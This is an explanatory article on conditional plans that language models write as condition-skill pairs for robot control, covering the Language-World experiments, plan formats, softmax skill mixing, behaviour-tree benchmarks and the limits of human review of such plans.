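# Conditional plans written by language models as a reviewable layer between instructions and robot control

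## What is a conditional plan, and where does it sit between an instruction and the motors?

A conditional plan is a fixed set of pairs that a language model writes before a robot starts a task. Each pair links a condition, such as "the gripper is above the handle", to a skill, such as "close the gripper". While the robot works, a smaller controller checks which conditions hold and carries out the matching skills, without further involvement from the language model. The whole plan is written in a few lines of ordinary English before the robot moves, so a person can read, change or reject it first.

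Conditional plans address an old difficulty in robotics. People give instructions in words ("open the drawer"), while motors need numbers many times a second, and the right numbers depend on where the arm and the drawer are. A large language model can sensibly describe how to open a drawer, but running it for every small movement takes a lot of computation. Zentner, Julian and colleagues (2023) proposed the conditional plan in *Conditionally Combining Robot Skills using Large Language Models* as a way to use the model's output without querying it during the task. The network that runs their plans has several orders of magnitude fewer parameters than a language model. They tested the idea in Language-World, their extension of Meta-World, a popular benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm.

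### The drawer-open plan

Their example is a plan for the task "drawer-open". Its five rows are paraphrased below. The row numbers are only labels.

| Row | Condition | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gripper is closed and is not near the drawer handle | Open the gripper |
| 2 | The gripper is not near the drawer handle | Bring the gripper to a point above the handle |
| 3 | The gripper is above the handle | Lower the gripper so that it is around the handle |
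| 4 | The gripper is open and is around the drawer | Close the gripper |
| 5 | The gripper is closed and is around the drawer | Pull the drawer open |

Suppose the arm starts away from the drawer with its gripper closed. The conditions in rows 1 and 2 are both true, so the controller needs a way to choose between opening the gripper and moving it. Once the gripper is open, only row 2's condition is true, and the arm moves to a point above the handle. That makes row 3's condition true, and the gripper is lowered around the handle. The gripper then closes under row 4, and the arm pulls under row 5.

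Suppose the handle slips out during the pull. Once the closed gripper is no longer near the handle, row 1's condition is true again, so the robot starts the approach over, even though the plan has no row for failure. Zentner and colleagues rely on this property. According to a comment in another of their plans, for picking up a puck, the robot will just go back to an earlier step after a missed grasp.

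The left-hand column holds the conditions, which are statements about the present state of the robot and its surroundings. Each condition is true or false at each moment while the robot runs. The right-hand column holds the skills, which are short behaviours, named in words, that a controller can carry out. Low-level control sits beneath the plan and turns the present state and the chosen skill into motor commands many times a second. A skill such as "pull the drawer open" doesn't specify the speed, force or path of the arm, so low-level control has to supply them.

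Grounding is the link between a word in the plan and what the robot's sensors measure or its motors do. A robot can't act on "near", for example, until someone defines what distance counts as near. In Language-World, a module called the query answering function does the grounding. It reads the simulator's state, not camera images, and computes 13 simple geometric relations between objects (such as "near", "below" and "in front of"), along with facts such as whether the gripper is closed. It also handles "not" and "and", so a plan can include a condition like the one in row 1.

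Skills need grounding too. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on directing groups of robots with language models, explains that planners in older robot software could use only a closed vocabulary of actions, so grounding meant binding a name such as pick(red_cup) to a skill that engineers had already built. The action might still fail because the cup was out of reach or the sensors were wrong, but the name always referred to something the robot could do. A language model that writes free text can name actions the robot has no skill for. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, which introduced the SayCan system, proposes grounding the model's output with value functions, which are learned estimates of how likely a skill is to work from the robot's present situation.

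The operator is the person who reads, edits, approves or rejects a plan before the robot acts. Zentner and colleagues note that plans can be written before the task, which leaves room for this kind of human oversight. *Skill Sequence Planning for Collaborative Multi-Robot Construction* (2026) describes the role in more detail. In its simulated building site, a worker sees a planned sequence of robot actions in plain language and approves it. If the worker picks a different feasible action, the robot carries that out and the central controller plans again. The sequences come from a conventional planning program, not a language model, and contain no conditions, but the worker has the same role as someone reviewing the drawer plan.

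### The definition and the three stages

Formally, a conditional plan P for a task is a set of pairs:

P = {(c₁, k₁), (c₂, k₂), …, (cₙ, kₙ)}

Each cᵢ is a condition and each kᵢ describes a skill in natural language. For the drawer, n is 5. In Language-World, the conditions must stay close to the sentence patterns that the query answering function can handle. If a model that answers questions about images replaced that function, the conditions could be written in unrestricted English.

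A conditional plan is a set of rows with no order, so shuffling the rows of the drawer plan doesn't change it. This is easy to forget because the table reads like a recipe and events usually do follow it from top to bottom. But when the conditions in rows 1 and 2 are both true, row 1 doesn't take priority for being first. The network that runs the plan blends the skills whose conditions are true, regardless of row order.

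Zentner and colleagues divide the process into three stages. In plan generation, which happens once per task, the language model receives a one-sentence task description and a few example plans for other tasks, and returns the pairs. Query evaluation happens while the robot runs. The query answering function takes the current state and returns an answer for every condition in the plan. In action decoding, a trained network called the action decoder takes the current state and a numerical code for the chosen skill, and outputs a motor action.

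In Zentner and colleagues' experiments, judging and decoding both run at every time step. An attempt at a task in Language-World lasts 500 time steps, so opening the drawer involves 500 rounds of both, all using one plan written beforehand. The same plan also has to work across many attempts, in which the benchmark randomly varies the starting state and the goal. Zentner and colleagues suggest that judging could run less often than decoding, because training lets the decoder make up for small lags. That would matter on a real robot, where a slow vision model might do the judging.

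The operator approves the plan after it is generated and before the other two stages. Plan generation is the only stage whose output is complete before the robot moves.

*Physical Agentic AI* describes a three-layer robot architecture that became dominant. A planner deliberates at the top, a controller handles behaviour at the bottom, and a sequencing layer between them came to dispatch actions, check their preconditions and recover from failures. A conditional plan written by a language model is in effect a script for the sequencing layer. Engineers wrote condition-action rules for robots long before language models existed.

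### Other things that go by the name of a plan

A plain list of steps has skills but no conditions. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* showed that large language models can break "make breakfast" down into steps such as "open fridge" without further training, though the steps often did not match any action the agent could take. A robot with only a list needs another way to tell when a step is over. The right-hand column of the drawer plan, taken alone, also does not cover what happens if the handle slips.

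Program code that a robot executes as written can do much more than a conditional plan. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that such programs allow loops, numerical parameters and conditions that depend on perception, and *ProgPrompt* (2022) has a language model write programs with assertions that the system checks between steps. A conditional plan can look similar. The format that worked best for Zentner and colleagues resembles Python, with an "if" statement for each pair, but their system never runs the code. It extracts the condition from each "if" statement, turns each function call into an English skill description, and works from those pairs. A programmer who reviewed the text as ordinary Python, where statements run from top to bottom, would misread it.

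Behaviour trees are closer to conditional plans. A behaviour tree has conditions and actions at its leaves and sends a periodic signal, the tick, down from the root (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026, *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*). *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that each tick starts again from the root, whereas a state machine continues from its previous state. A conditional plan also checks everything afresh. In a tree, however, the order of branches can matter. A "fallback" node tries its branches in turn until one succeeds or is still running, so the author can rank one behaviour above another. A conditional plan is a set of pairs, and can express a ranking only through the wording of its conditions.

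In classical AI planning, "conditional plan" has a different established meaning, a branching tree of actions. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey of planning with logic programs, gives the example of a robot that must lock a closed window without knowing whether it is already locked. The robot checks the window, then flips the lock if the window is unlocked and does nothing otherwise. It chooses a branch once, when it checks the window. The formalism also requires the possible results of a check to exclude one another, so two branches can never both apply. The definition that Zentner and colleagues use has no such requirement, as rows 1 and 2 of the drawer plan show. Programs have produced plans with conditionals since at least Warren's Warplan-C in 1976.

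Finally, a robot may have no written plan at all. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language-action model as one that takes images and an instruction and directly generates control commands, which excludes systems that only choose among pre-trained skills. In the simplest designs, an operator has nothing to read. Some of these models do produce text before they act, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes two of them. The model π0.5 predicts a subtask in words before it predicts movements, and in Hi Robot one network passes such subtasks to a second network that controls the robot. But this text appears piece by piece while the robot is working, so nobody can approve all of it beforehand.

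### The claim about human review

Zentner and colleagues present the conditional plan mainly as an efficient way to control a robot. They also write that their method gives more control than other approaches that use language models, "since a human can inspect or edit the conditional plan before it is used". They add that the plan can make the robot easier to understand, because it describes in words which skill the robot is using and why.

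The paper asserts that inspecting and editing plans is beneficial but does not test this. Its experiments measure how well a simulated robot completes tasks with different language models, plan formats and amounts of training data. No participant reads a plan, looks for mistakes in it or decides whether to approve it. The language model wrote four plans for each task, and the later experiments used the best of the four. All four had already been run in simulation, so the best was presumably chosen by its success there, without anyone reading the plans. The operator of a real robot would want to know that a plan was bad before running it.

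Zentner and colleagues report that many of the generated plans were of low quality, despite repeated attempts and a variety of formats, so a reviewer would certainly have had errors to catch. They used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are now old, and newer models may well write better plans. Reviewers would then see fewer bad rows, but that wouldn't change whether they notice the ones they see.

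Part of the claim is true by construction. The text exists before the robot moves, and the controller takes its conditions and skills from that text, so an operator who changes a row changes what the controller works from. Only experiments with people can show whether those who inspect a plan find what is wrong with it. Whether the robot then does what the plan describes depends on grounding. An operator can approve "near the drawer handle" without knowing what distance the query answering function counts as near, or "close the gripper" without knowing what the action decoder has learned to do with those words.

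## How does a language model write a conditional plan?

A language model writes a conditional plan by continuing a pattern. Zentner and colleagues put example plans in the prompt rather than training their models to write plans.

### The prompt

Zentner and colleagues wrote plans by hand for the ten tasks of MT10, a standard subset of the 50 Meta-World tasks. For each of the 50 tasks, they then built a prompt from three of these plans. They always included the plan for "pick-place", in which the arm picks up a puck and holds it at a target location, because its skills are useful in many other tasks. The other two plans came from the tasks whose one-sentence descriptions were closest to that task's description. They measured closeness by string edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This measure ignores meaning, so instructions to open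 and to close the same object count as similar.

The prompt ended with the new task's name and description, formatted like those in the examples. If the new task was one of the ten with a hand-written plan, Zentner and colleagues left that plan out so the model couldn't repeat it. They don't mention giving the models a list of the available skills or of the conditions the simulator can judge, so the models apparently had to infer both from three examples.

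Zentner and colleagues tried nine plan formats, which are layouts for the examples. They prompted each model four times for every combination of task and format, which gave 1,800 plans per model.

### The chain_py format

The Python-like format that worked best is called chain_py. It uses chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. A chain_py plan opens with the task's name and description, followed by a numbered list of steps in comments, which are lines that a programming language ignores. For the puck, the steps are to put the gripper above it, drop the gripper around it, close the gripper and move the puck to the goal. The conditions and skills follow this outline, often with more comments that explain them.

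The first "if" line for the puck is `if check("the robot's gripper is not above the puck"):`, and the line below it is `robot.place("gripper above puck")`. The text inside `check(...)` becomes the condition, and a simple search-and-replace rule turns the second line into the skill "place the gripper above the puck". The whole plan yields four pairs:

| Condition, shortened | Call written by the model | Skill in the pair |
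|---|---|---|
| Gripper not above puck | `robot.place("gripper above puck")` | Place the gripper above the puck |
| Gripper open and not around puck | `robot.drop("gripper around puck")` | Drop the gripper around the puck |
| Gripper open and near puck | `robot.close("gripper around puck")` | Close the gripper around the puck |
| Gripper closed and above puck | `robot.place("puck at goal")` | Place the puck at the goal |

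The conversion removes the comments. An operator who reads the original text sees the numbered steps and the explanations, but the controller receives only the pairs. A comment could describe a sensible step that doesn't match the condition under it, and the robot would follow the condition.

In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for a choice similar to writing plans as imitation code. Language models write and edit code well because they have seen a great deal of it in training, and people with little programming background can usually follow a conditional statement.

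### Results with the 2023 models

Zentner and colleagues tested plans from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in simulation on all 50 tasks. They used 30 scripted skills (simple hand-made controllers) and matched each condition and skill in a plan to the nearest one the simulator supported. The scripted skills can complete all ten MT10 tasks more than 90% of the time when a person matches the skills to the conditions, so a failure on one of those tasks suggests a problem with the plan or the automatic matching. Failures on the other 40 are harder to interpret because the skills were not designed for those tasks, and even a good plan may have failed for lack of a suitable skill.

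The plan format made a large difference to how many tasks succeeded. With the same skills, PaLM 2 could barely perform 3 of the 50 tasks using the worst format, but reliably performed 15 using the best. The best format depended on the model. GPT-3.5 did best with basic_py_md, which uses Markdown, a simple way of marking up plain text. Zentner and colleagues attribute this to the Markdown in that model's training. Across the three models, the plans succeeded on 5 to 10 tasks beyond the ten for which the skills were made.

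All three models kept fairly consistently to the expected format, but many of their plans were of low quality, presumably because of errors in what they told the robot to do. Zentner and colleagues did not count the errors by type, so it is unclear how often a plan lacked a step, named the wrong skill or attached a skill to the wrong condition. They suggested better prompting and more hand-written plans, which could be used directly or to train a model.

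### Condition-skill rules from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test with newer models, so it isn't known how many of the 50 tasks a 2026 model would solve. The nearest recent work, *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf, 2026), uses Playful, a scripting language in which each statement links an action to the conditions under which it should run. As in a conditional plan, the order of the statements doesn't matter and the robot checks all of them continuously. A Playful script can also assign priorities, which a conditional plan can't. If two actions both need the robot's head, the one with the higher priority gets it.

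Berenz and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a description of the Playful language, a tutorial and the programming interface of Pepper, a humanoid robot. They asked for a greeter that waves at people and approaches them, and a guardian that patrols a spot and politely keeps people away. The model had no ready-made skills to use, so it also wrote the Python code for sensing and moving. It produced working versions of both behaviours in a single pass, although it had not been trained on Playful.

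Without design guidelines, the model put much of the decision-making in the Python code, where someone reading the script would not see it. Berenz and colleagues counted 40 logical elements in the scripts and 41 in the Python, so an operator who approved those scripts would have seen about half of the logic. An expert then added design guidelines to the prompt, including that the script must fully describe the behaviour and make safety constraints visible. With these guidelines, the counts were 76 in the scripts and 19 in the Python. The 2023 procedure doesn't have this problem, because nothing the model writes outside the pairs runs.

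This was a small proof of concept with one robot and two simple behaviours. Berenz and colleagues call the scripts easy to understand but leave user studies to future work.

Emunds and colleagues had a language model draft rules of the same general shape for video games. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, and the rules determine which of three learned skills to use: surfacing, fighting enemies or rescuing divers. For example, the submarine surfaces if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. They found that the generated code generally made sense but still needed work, and they expect the user to check it and, where necessary, correct thresholds and the priority of rules. Someone has to decide how little oxygen counts as "low" and whether a nearby enemy matters more than a nearby diver, and a rule can read well in English even if either decision is wrong.

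A language model can also write the code that a skill library would otherwise provide. In *HuGo* (2026), the model gets descriptions of what a humanoid robot observes and of the commands its low-level controller accepts. From these it writes a program that determines where the robot stands, where it reaches and when it moves to the next stage. The program runs at every time step, as a conditional plan does, but an operator has no separate list of named skills to check it against.

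### Behaviour trees from newer models

Most of the recent measurements concern behaviour trees. According to *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026), early studies often used language models only to fill in fixed tree templates, but more recent systems write the whole tree. Trees have stricter syntax than chain_py and can express order and priority, so success rates for trees are only indirect evidence about conditional plans.

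*BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 52 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. Each model received a task description and a list of the robot's actions, and had to return a tree in XML, a structured text format. Some runs also included one example tree. A tree succeeded if it ran and reached the goal. A program also checked the syntax and action names, and three experts voted on whether each tree's logic fitted the task. The table gives the results for two leading general-purpose models of 2025, with the percentages for error types converted to counts. One tree can have several errors.

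| Model | Example trees in prompt | Easy tasks solved (of 18) | Medium (of 18) | Hard (of 16) | Faulty XML (of 52) | Unlisted actions (of 52) | Wrong logic (of 52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0 | 17 | 15 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1 | 18 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 17 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

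The easy tasks, such as driving through a series of waypoints, were close to solved, but the hard ones, which involve recovering from faults, unfamiliar actions and more complex reasoning, were not. A single example helped both models a good deal, as the choice of format had helped PaLM 2. With it, GPT-5 Thinking stopped using unlisted actions, but the experts still found wrong logic in 6 of its trees, compared with 7 without the example.

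Izzo and colleagues also trained a small model on about 5,200 trees. It solved 44 of the 52 tasks without an example, while GPT-5 Thinking solved 37. Their headline success rates of 90% and 98% come from a version that also detects errors and regenerates faulty trees or parts of trees, which the GPT-5 runs could not do. The same additions raised Claude Opus 4.1's total without an example from 34 tasks to 40.

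Newer models do even better when the robot supplies the vocabulary for the plan. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), the language model queried the robot for its skills, their parameters and the permitted tree structures before writing a behavior tree. The robot's software then checked the tree and sent it back for correction if it broke the rules. On 110 simulated household tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a valid tree on the first attempt 108 times and completed 101 tasks. Gemma4:31b, a much smaller open model, wrote a valid tree on the first attempt 97 times but completed only 55 tasks.

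Gemma's two numbers differ because some errors get past a check of syntax and vocabulary. Gemma failed 55 tasks. In 5 of them it never produced a valid tree. In 37 the tree was valid but failed while running, usually because of faulty logic, such as trying to grasp an object with the gripper already full. In the other 13 the tree ran to its end without reaching the goal. Gemma did worst on the 12 tasks with a built-in "otherwise", such as searching the pantry, then the fridge, and putting the bread on the table if it turned up. It completed none of them. After Salfity and colleagues added ready-made tree fragments for common patterns like this search, Gemma completed 7 of the 12. Its total rose to 91 of 110, and Sonnet's to 106.

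Newer models probably write better plans, but comparing 106 out of 110 with PaLM 2's 15 out of 50 can't separate that improvement from the effects of better information and easier skills. The household robot had large, dependable skills such as "navigate" and "pick", and the model was given their exact names and parameters. PaLM 2 had to guide an arm through small movements, with skills that nobody had designed for most of the tasks.

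Some systems rely on the user to catch the remaining logical errors. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) starts from a behaviour tree that software has extracted from a video of a person doing the task. A language model revises the tree when the user asks for a change or adds a fact, such as that a cup is full. The system automatically repairs structural faults, such as an unclosed element. The user checks the logic for mistakes and can go back to the previous version.

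Requests that the robot can't fulfil produce a different kind of error. Salfity and colleagues tried ten of these, including requests that called for speech or for counting objects, and counted declining to write a tree as correct. Sonnet declined 7 of the 10 in simulation and Gemma declined 5. With a real wheeled robot that had fewer skills, both declined 7. In most of the other cases, the model wrote a valid tree for something similar that the robot could do. When asked to call the elevator, for example, it combined "navigate" and "wait", neither of which calls the elevator. Such a tree uses only skills that exist and passes the robot's check, so an operator has to compare it with the original request to notice the error.

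## How does the plan select and shape the robot's movements?

Zentner and colleagues used scripted skills to move the arm when they compared language models and plan formats. Their main method instead trains a network to move the arm through behavioural cloning, which means learning to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. The network takes the conditional plan as one of its inputs, so they call the method plan conditioned behavioural cloning.

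The network gives every row of the drawer plan a weight, mixes all the skills in those proportions and moves the robot according to the mixture. Someone reading the plan would instead expect the controller to find the row that applies and carry out its skill. In many states one row may have nearly all the weight, so the difference hardly matters. It matters when two conditions are true at once, as they are when the arm starts away from the drawer with its gripper closed.

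### The computation, step by step

1. An encoder turns each skill description kᵢ into a vector zᵢ, a list of numbers that serves as a code for the skill. The descriptions don't change during the task, so the codes don't either.

2. At each time step, the query answering function judges every condition cᵢ in the present state s. The result is qᵢ, which is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false.

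3. A formula called the softmax turns these results into weights, which are all positive and add up to 1:

 wᵢ = exp(b qᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(b qⱼ)

4. The network multiplies each skill's code by its weight and adds up the results to get a single code:

 z = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

5. The action decoder takes z and the state s and outputs a motor action.

The scale b sets how much more weight a row gets when its condition is true. A true row gets exp(b) times the weight of a false row, which is about 2.7 times at b = 1 and about 22,000 times at b = 10. A false row's weight is never exactly zero, so it always contributes something to the mixture.

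Training determines what the decoder does with the code. A demonstration is a series of states, each paired with the action that an expert took in that state. For each pair in a small batch, the network goes through the five steps and produces its own action. The training program then computes the mean squared error between the two:

L = (1/N) Σₜ ‖D(sₜ, zₜ) − aₜ‖²

D is the action decoder, aₜ is the demonstrated action in state sₜ, zₜ is the mixed code for that state, and N is the number of pairs in the batch. The program trains the network by gradient descent, changing its internal numbers slightly in the direction that reduces L, then repeating with another batch. Zentner and colleagues write in one place that they train both the skill encoding and the decoder, but in another that gradient descent adjusts only the decoder.

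The demonstrations aren't labeled with the skill the expert was using, so the decoder learns what "close the gripper" means from the actions experts took while row 4's condition was true. If experts also nudged the hand forward in those states, the nudge becomes part of the skill. The plan can therefore be right even when a learned skill doesn't match its name. Training with squared error also pushes the decoder toward the mean of the experts' actions when they acted differently in the same state and under the same code.

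Other systems divide the demonstrations into skills first. *Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (2025) presents BLADE, which takes a few demonstrations with descriptions in words and cuts each recording into segments according to which object the robot is touching. A language model then proposes a description of each behaviour, including the conditions it needs beforehand and the effects it should have. Each behaviour has its own stretch of recorded movement, which someone could play back to see what the behaviour's name refers to. Plan-conditioned behavioural cloning has no such segments, although one could sort the recorded states by which conditions were true.

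### The drawer plan in numbers

The drawer plan has five rows, so the weights are easy to work out. The figures below are calculated from the formula for two example values of b, not measured on the trained network.

| State of the arm | True rows | Each true row, b = 1 | Each false row, b = 1 | Each true row, b = 10 | Each false row, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the handle, gripper open | 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.9998 | 0.00005 |
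| Away from the handle, gripper closed | 1 and 2 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |
| Beside the handle and near it, gripper closed | None | – | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |

In the first state, only row 2's condition is true. At b = 1, its weight is exp(1) / (exp(1) + 4), or 2.718 / 6.718, which is 0.40. The other 0.60 of the mixture comes from the four skills whose conditions are false. At b = 10, the weight of row 2 is above 0.999, and the controller behaves almost as if it had picked that row alone. With five rows, a scale of about 6 is enough to give a single true row 99% of the weight.

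In the second state, the gripper is closed at the start of the task. Rows 1 and 2 are both true, and each gets about half the weight at b = 10. If the code for "open the gripper" were (1, 0) and the code for moving above the handle were (0, 1), the decoder would receive (0.5, 0.5). That isn't the code for either skill, and no row of the plan describes it. Raising b doesn't help, because the formula always gives two true rows equal weight.

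In the third state, the closed gripper is right beside the handle but neither above it nor around it. None of the five conditions is true, so every row gets a weight of 0.2 whatever the value of b. Five false conditions produce the same weights as five true ones would, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the results. The decoder receives the average of all five codes and still outputs an action. The robot therefore keeps moving in a way the plan doesn't describe, although an operator might reasonably expect it to stop when no condition is true.

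A designer could add a rule that stops the arm when every condition is false, since the query answering function already produces the answers the rule would need. Zentner and colleagues don't describe such a rule. They aimed to complete simulated tasks, and an arm that stopped whenever no condition was true would usually fail, while one that kept moving might reach a state that the plan covers.

### The missing scale

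Zentner and colleagues write that in the third step, the network evaluates each condition to form an "attention vector" across the skills, then uses the softmax of that vector to mix the codes. They give no formula for the weights and no value for the scale b. Plain softmax is equivalent to b = 1, but the network could also multiply the results by a larger number before applying softmax.

The released software doesn't resolve this question. The *Language-World* page on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, lists three main components: the task descriptions, the scripted skills and the query answering function. The list doesn't include the action decoder or its training code.

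Good results in the experiments wouldn't reveal b either, because a network can learn to work with a small value. At b = 1 with one true condition, the mixed code for the drawer plan is

z = 0.15 (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅) + 0.26 z_true

The sum in brackets is the same throughout the task. Only the last term changes when the active row changes, so the decoder can still learn to tell the rows apart.

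The scale matters more for someone who edits a plan. At b = 1, the sum in brackets lets each row affect the robot's movements even in states where its condition is false. Suppose an operator rewrites only the skill in row 1. While the robot is pulling the drawer under row 5, about 15% of the mixture now comes from the new wording. Adding a sixth row would lower the weight of a single true row from 0.40 to 0.35 in every such state, and in a plan with 20 rows it would be about 0.13. At b = 10, the same rewrite would change about 0.005% of the mixture, and a single true row would keep more than 99.9% of the weight even among 20. Changing one row therefore leaves the behaviour under the others almost unchanged, as operators naturally assume, if b is large but not if it is 1.

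A developer who wants plans to be editable can therefore do something simple, which is to choose a large b and publish it.

### The order on the page and the order in the controller

The chain_py format adds to the difficulty because it looks like ordinary Python. The plan for picking up the puck makes sense when read that way. The program would check the second condition only after the first movement had finished, so running through the plan once would be enough to pick up the puck.

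The controller judges all four conditions at once, before any movement. Suppose the gripper is open and off to one side of the puck. The first condition is true because the gripper is not above the puck, and the second is true because it is open and not around the puck. At a large b, the decoder gets a code halfway between "place the gripper above the puck" and "drop the gripper around the puck". According to a comment in the plan, the gripper goes above the puck first to avoid bumping it, but the controller never receives the comments, and the pairs don't specify the order of the movements.

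This is because z is a sum, so the order of its terms does not affect the result. An operator who notices the problem and moves the first "if" statement further up, or moves the more important safety rule to the top of a longer plan, does not change what the robot does.

Zentner and colleagues compare running a plan to evaluating a single "switch" statement, which programmers use to choose among several branches. The comparison fits when exactly one condition is true and b is large. It misleads when conditions overlap, because a programmer would expect the switch to select one branch, but the controller mixes two.

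The drawer plan has a stronger version of the same problem. Row 2 has the same condition as row 1, except that it doesn't require the gripper to be closed. Every state that satisfies row 1 therefore also satisfies row 2, so "open the gripper" never gets more than half the weight. The controller always blends row 1 with row 2, even though the plan lists row 1 as a separate first step.

How much harm this does depends on the skills. Opening the gripper and moving towards the handle use different motors, so an arm can do both at once and a mixture of the two might look sensible. But moving across to a point above the puck and moving down around it use the same motors, and a naive mixture would be a diagonal path into the side of the puck.

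Training can correct for this, because the decoder also receives the state and its demonstrations include states in which both conditions were true. If the experts always moved above the puck first, the decoder can learn to produce that movement when it receives the half-and-half code and the gripper is off to one side. The robot would then behave well because of the demonstrations, not the plan. This correction isn't available for mixtures that did not appear in training, which are more likely on a new task.

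An operator could fix the drawer plan by adding "the gripper is open" to row 2's condition. Rows 1 and 2 could then never both be true, and at b = 10 the controller would open the gripper first, as the table suggests. But a decoder trained on drawer-opening demonstrations with the original plan always received the mixed code at that point in the task. After the edit, it would receive the pure code for "open the gripper", which may have appeared in its training only for other tasks or not at all. The edited plan is clearer to a reader but might work worse until someone retrains the decoder.

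Zentner and colleagues present the ability to fine-tune a plan's behaviour with demonstrations as an advantage, and it is one for performance. But more training can also change what the robot does under a plan even when the text stays the same, so the robot may no longer behave as it did when an operator approved that text.

### Why the network mixes skills at all

The controller mixes rows because Zentner and colleagues wanted the whole path from conditions to actions to be differentiable, which means that a small change anywhere along it produces a small, calculable change in the action. Gradient descent needs this. Picking only the top-scoring row would make the controller easier to read, but a slight change in how strongly a condition held would then usually change nothing and occasionally switch the skill altogether. Gradient descent could not use either result to improve the judgement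 of conditions.

In Zentner and colleagues' experiments, though, training could not improve the conditions because it did not change the query answering function. A controller that picked one row could have been used to train the decoder just as well from the same demonstrations, given some rule for when several conditions held or none did. Mixing rows would help if a model judged the conditions from images, because gradient descent could then train that model along with the decoder. They suggest this for real robots but did not try it.

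Training the judging model to reduce the error in the robot's actions would have a drawback for the operator, because it could change what a condition means without changing its wording. If the demonstrations fitted better when "near the handle" became true at ten centimetres instead of five, training could move the threshold to ten, and the plan would read the same. A fixed query answering function at least keeps the meaning of each condition constant, so it is better suited to a plan that somebody has approved.

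### The demonstrations

Zentner and colleagues trained networks in three settings with different amounts of data. The "target task" is the task they tested a network on. The totals come from multiplying the figures they reported.

| Setting | Demonstrations of each MT10 task | Demonstrations of the target task | Total per network | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 100 | None beyond those for MT10 | 1,000 | 1 for all 50 tasks |
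| Few-shot | 10 | 10 | 500 | 1 for all 50 tasks |
| One-shot | 100 | 1 extra | 1,001 | 50, one per task |

In the zero-shot setting, the network has to perform 40 tasks for which it has a plan but no demonstrations. This setting depends most on the plan, because the decoder has to reuse movements from the ten MT10 tasks under new combinations of conditions. The Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, part of Meta-World's documentation, lists opening a drawer among those ten, so the network had 100 demonstrations of it.

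The few-shot network trains on half as many demonstrations in total but spreads them over all 50 tasks, so it has seen every task before the test. In both settings, each training batch contains an equal number of examples from every task, so no single task dominates.

The one-shot setting needs a different training method. A network trained on a single demonstration could memorise the path to one drawer position and fail when the benchmark moved the drawer. If it trained on all the data in proportion, the new task would have little effect on what it learned. Assuming that each demonstration covers the full 500 time steps, the target task would supply 500 examples and the ten other tasks 500,000.

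Zentner and colleagues address this with a method they call 1:1 data mixing. Half of each training batch comes from the single demonstration of the target task, and the other half is split equally among the ten base tasks. Their batches had fewer than 200 time steps. A batch of 180, for example, would contain 90 examples from the target task and 9 from each base task. The network mostly learns the target task, while the other examples keep it from relying on the details of the one demonstration. They took the idea from earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error. According to the paper, the small batches also help prevent memorisation.

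### The results

Zentner and colleagues compared their network with a baseline called descriptor conditioning, which gets the state and the one-sentence task description, such as "push the button on the coffee machine", but no plan. They trained both networks with the same data, error measure and procedure, and repeated each training run four times from different random starts.

They report the results as curves over the 50 tasks, which show how many tasks reach each level of success, and state few numbers in words. The main findings are:

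- Networks trained on demonstrations did better than the scripted skills running the same kind of plans.
- Networks with plans kept up a higher and more consistent level of success across many tasks than networks with only the task description.
- Adding a single demonstration to the zero-shot data raised performance significantly on several tasks and brought success above zero on every task, even though starting positions and goals varied at random.

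The last result is impressive for one demonstration, but "above zero" would include a network that opened a drawer once in a hundred attempts. The single demonstration was also in addition to 1,000 demonstrations of other tasks, which already included ten of the 50 target tasks.

Zentner and colleagues contrast their data with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, which often needs at least 10,000 attempts to get any success. Their method uses far less data, but the two kinds of data aren't equivalent, because an expert's demonstration shows a complete solution, while a learner that works by trial and error has to find one by chance. Comparisons with results from other papers also need some care. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), which Zentner and Julian co-wrote, reports that Meta-World has undergone numerous undocumented changes since its introduction, which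 make it harder to compare methods fairly. The comparison between plans and task descriptions is safer, because both networks ran in the same study.

That comparison supports the view that plans help, but it is less clear which part of the plan helps. A network with a plan receives three things that the baseline lacks: the language model's idea of how to do the task, a division of the task into skills that recur elsewhere, and the answers of the query answering function. The answers alone could help a good deal. They directly indicate whether the gripper is around an object, which the baseline must infer from coordinates, and they can cover walls and other fixed objects that are missing from the state the network observes. Testing one network with the answers but no skill descriptions, and another with a deliberately wrong plan, would help to separate these effects. The second test would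 matter most to an operator, because if a network performed just as well with the wrong plan, reading the plan would be a poor way to predict what the robot will do.

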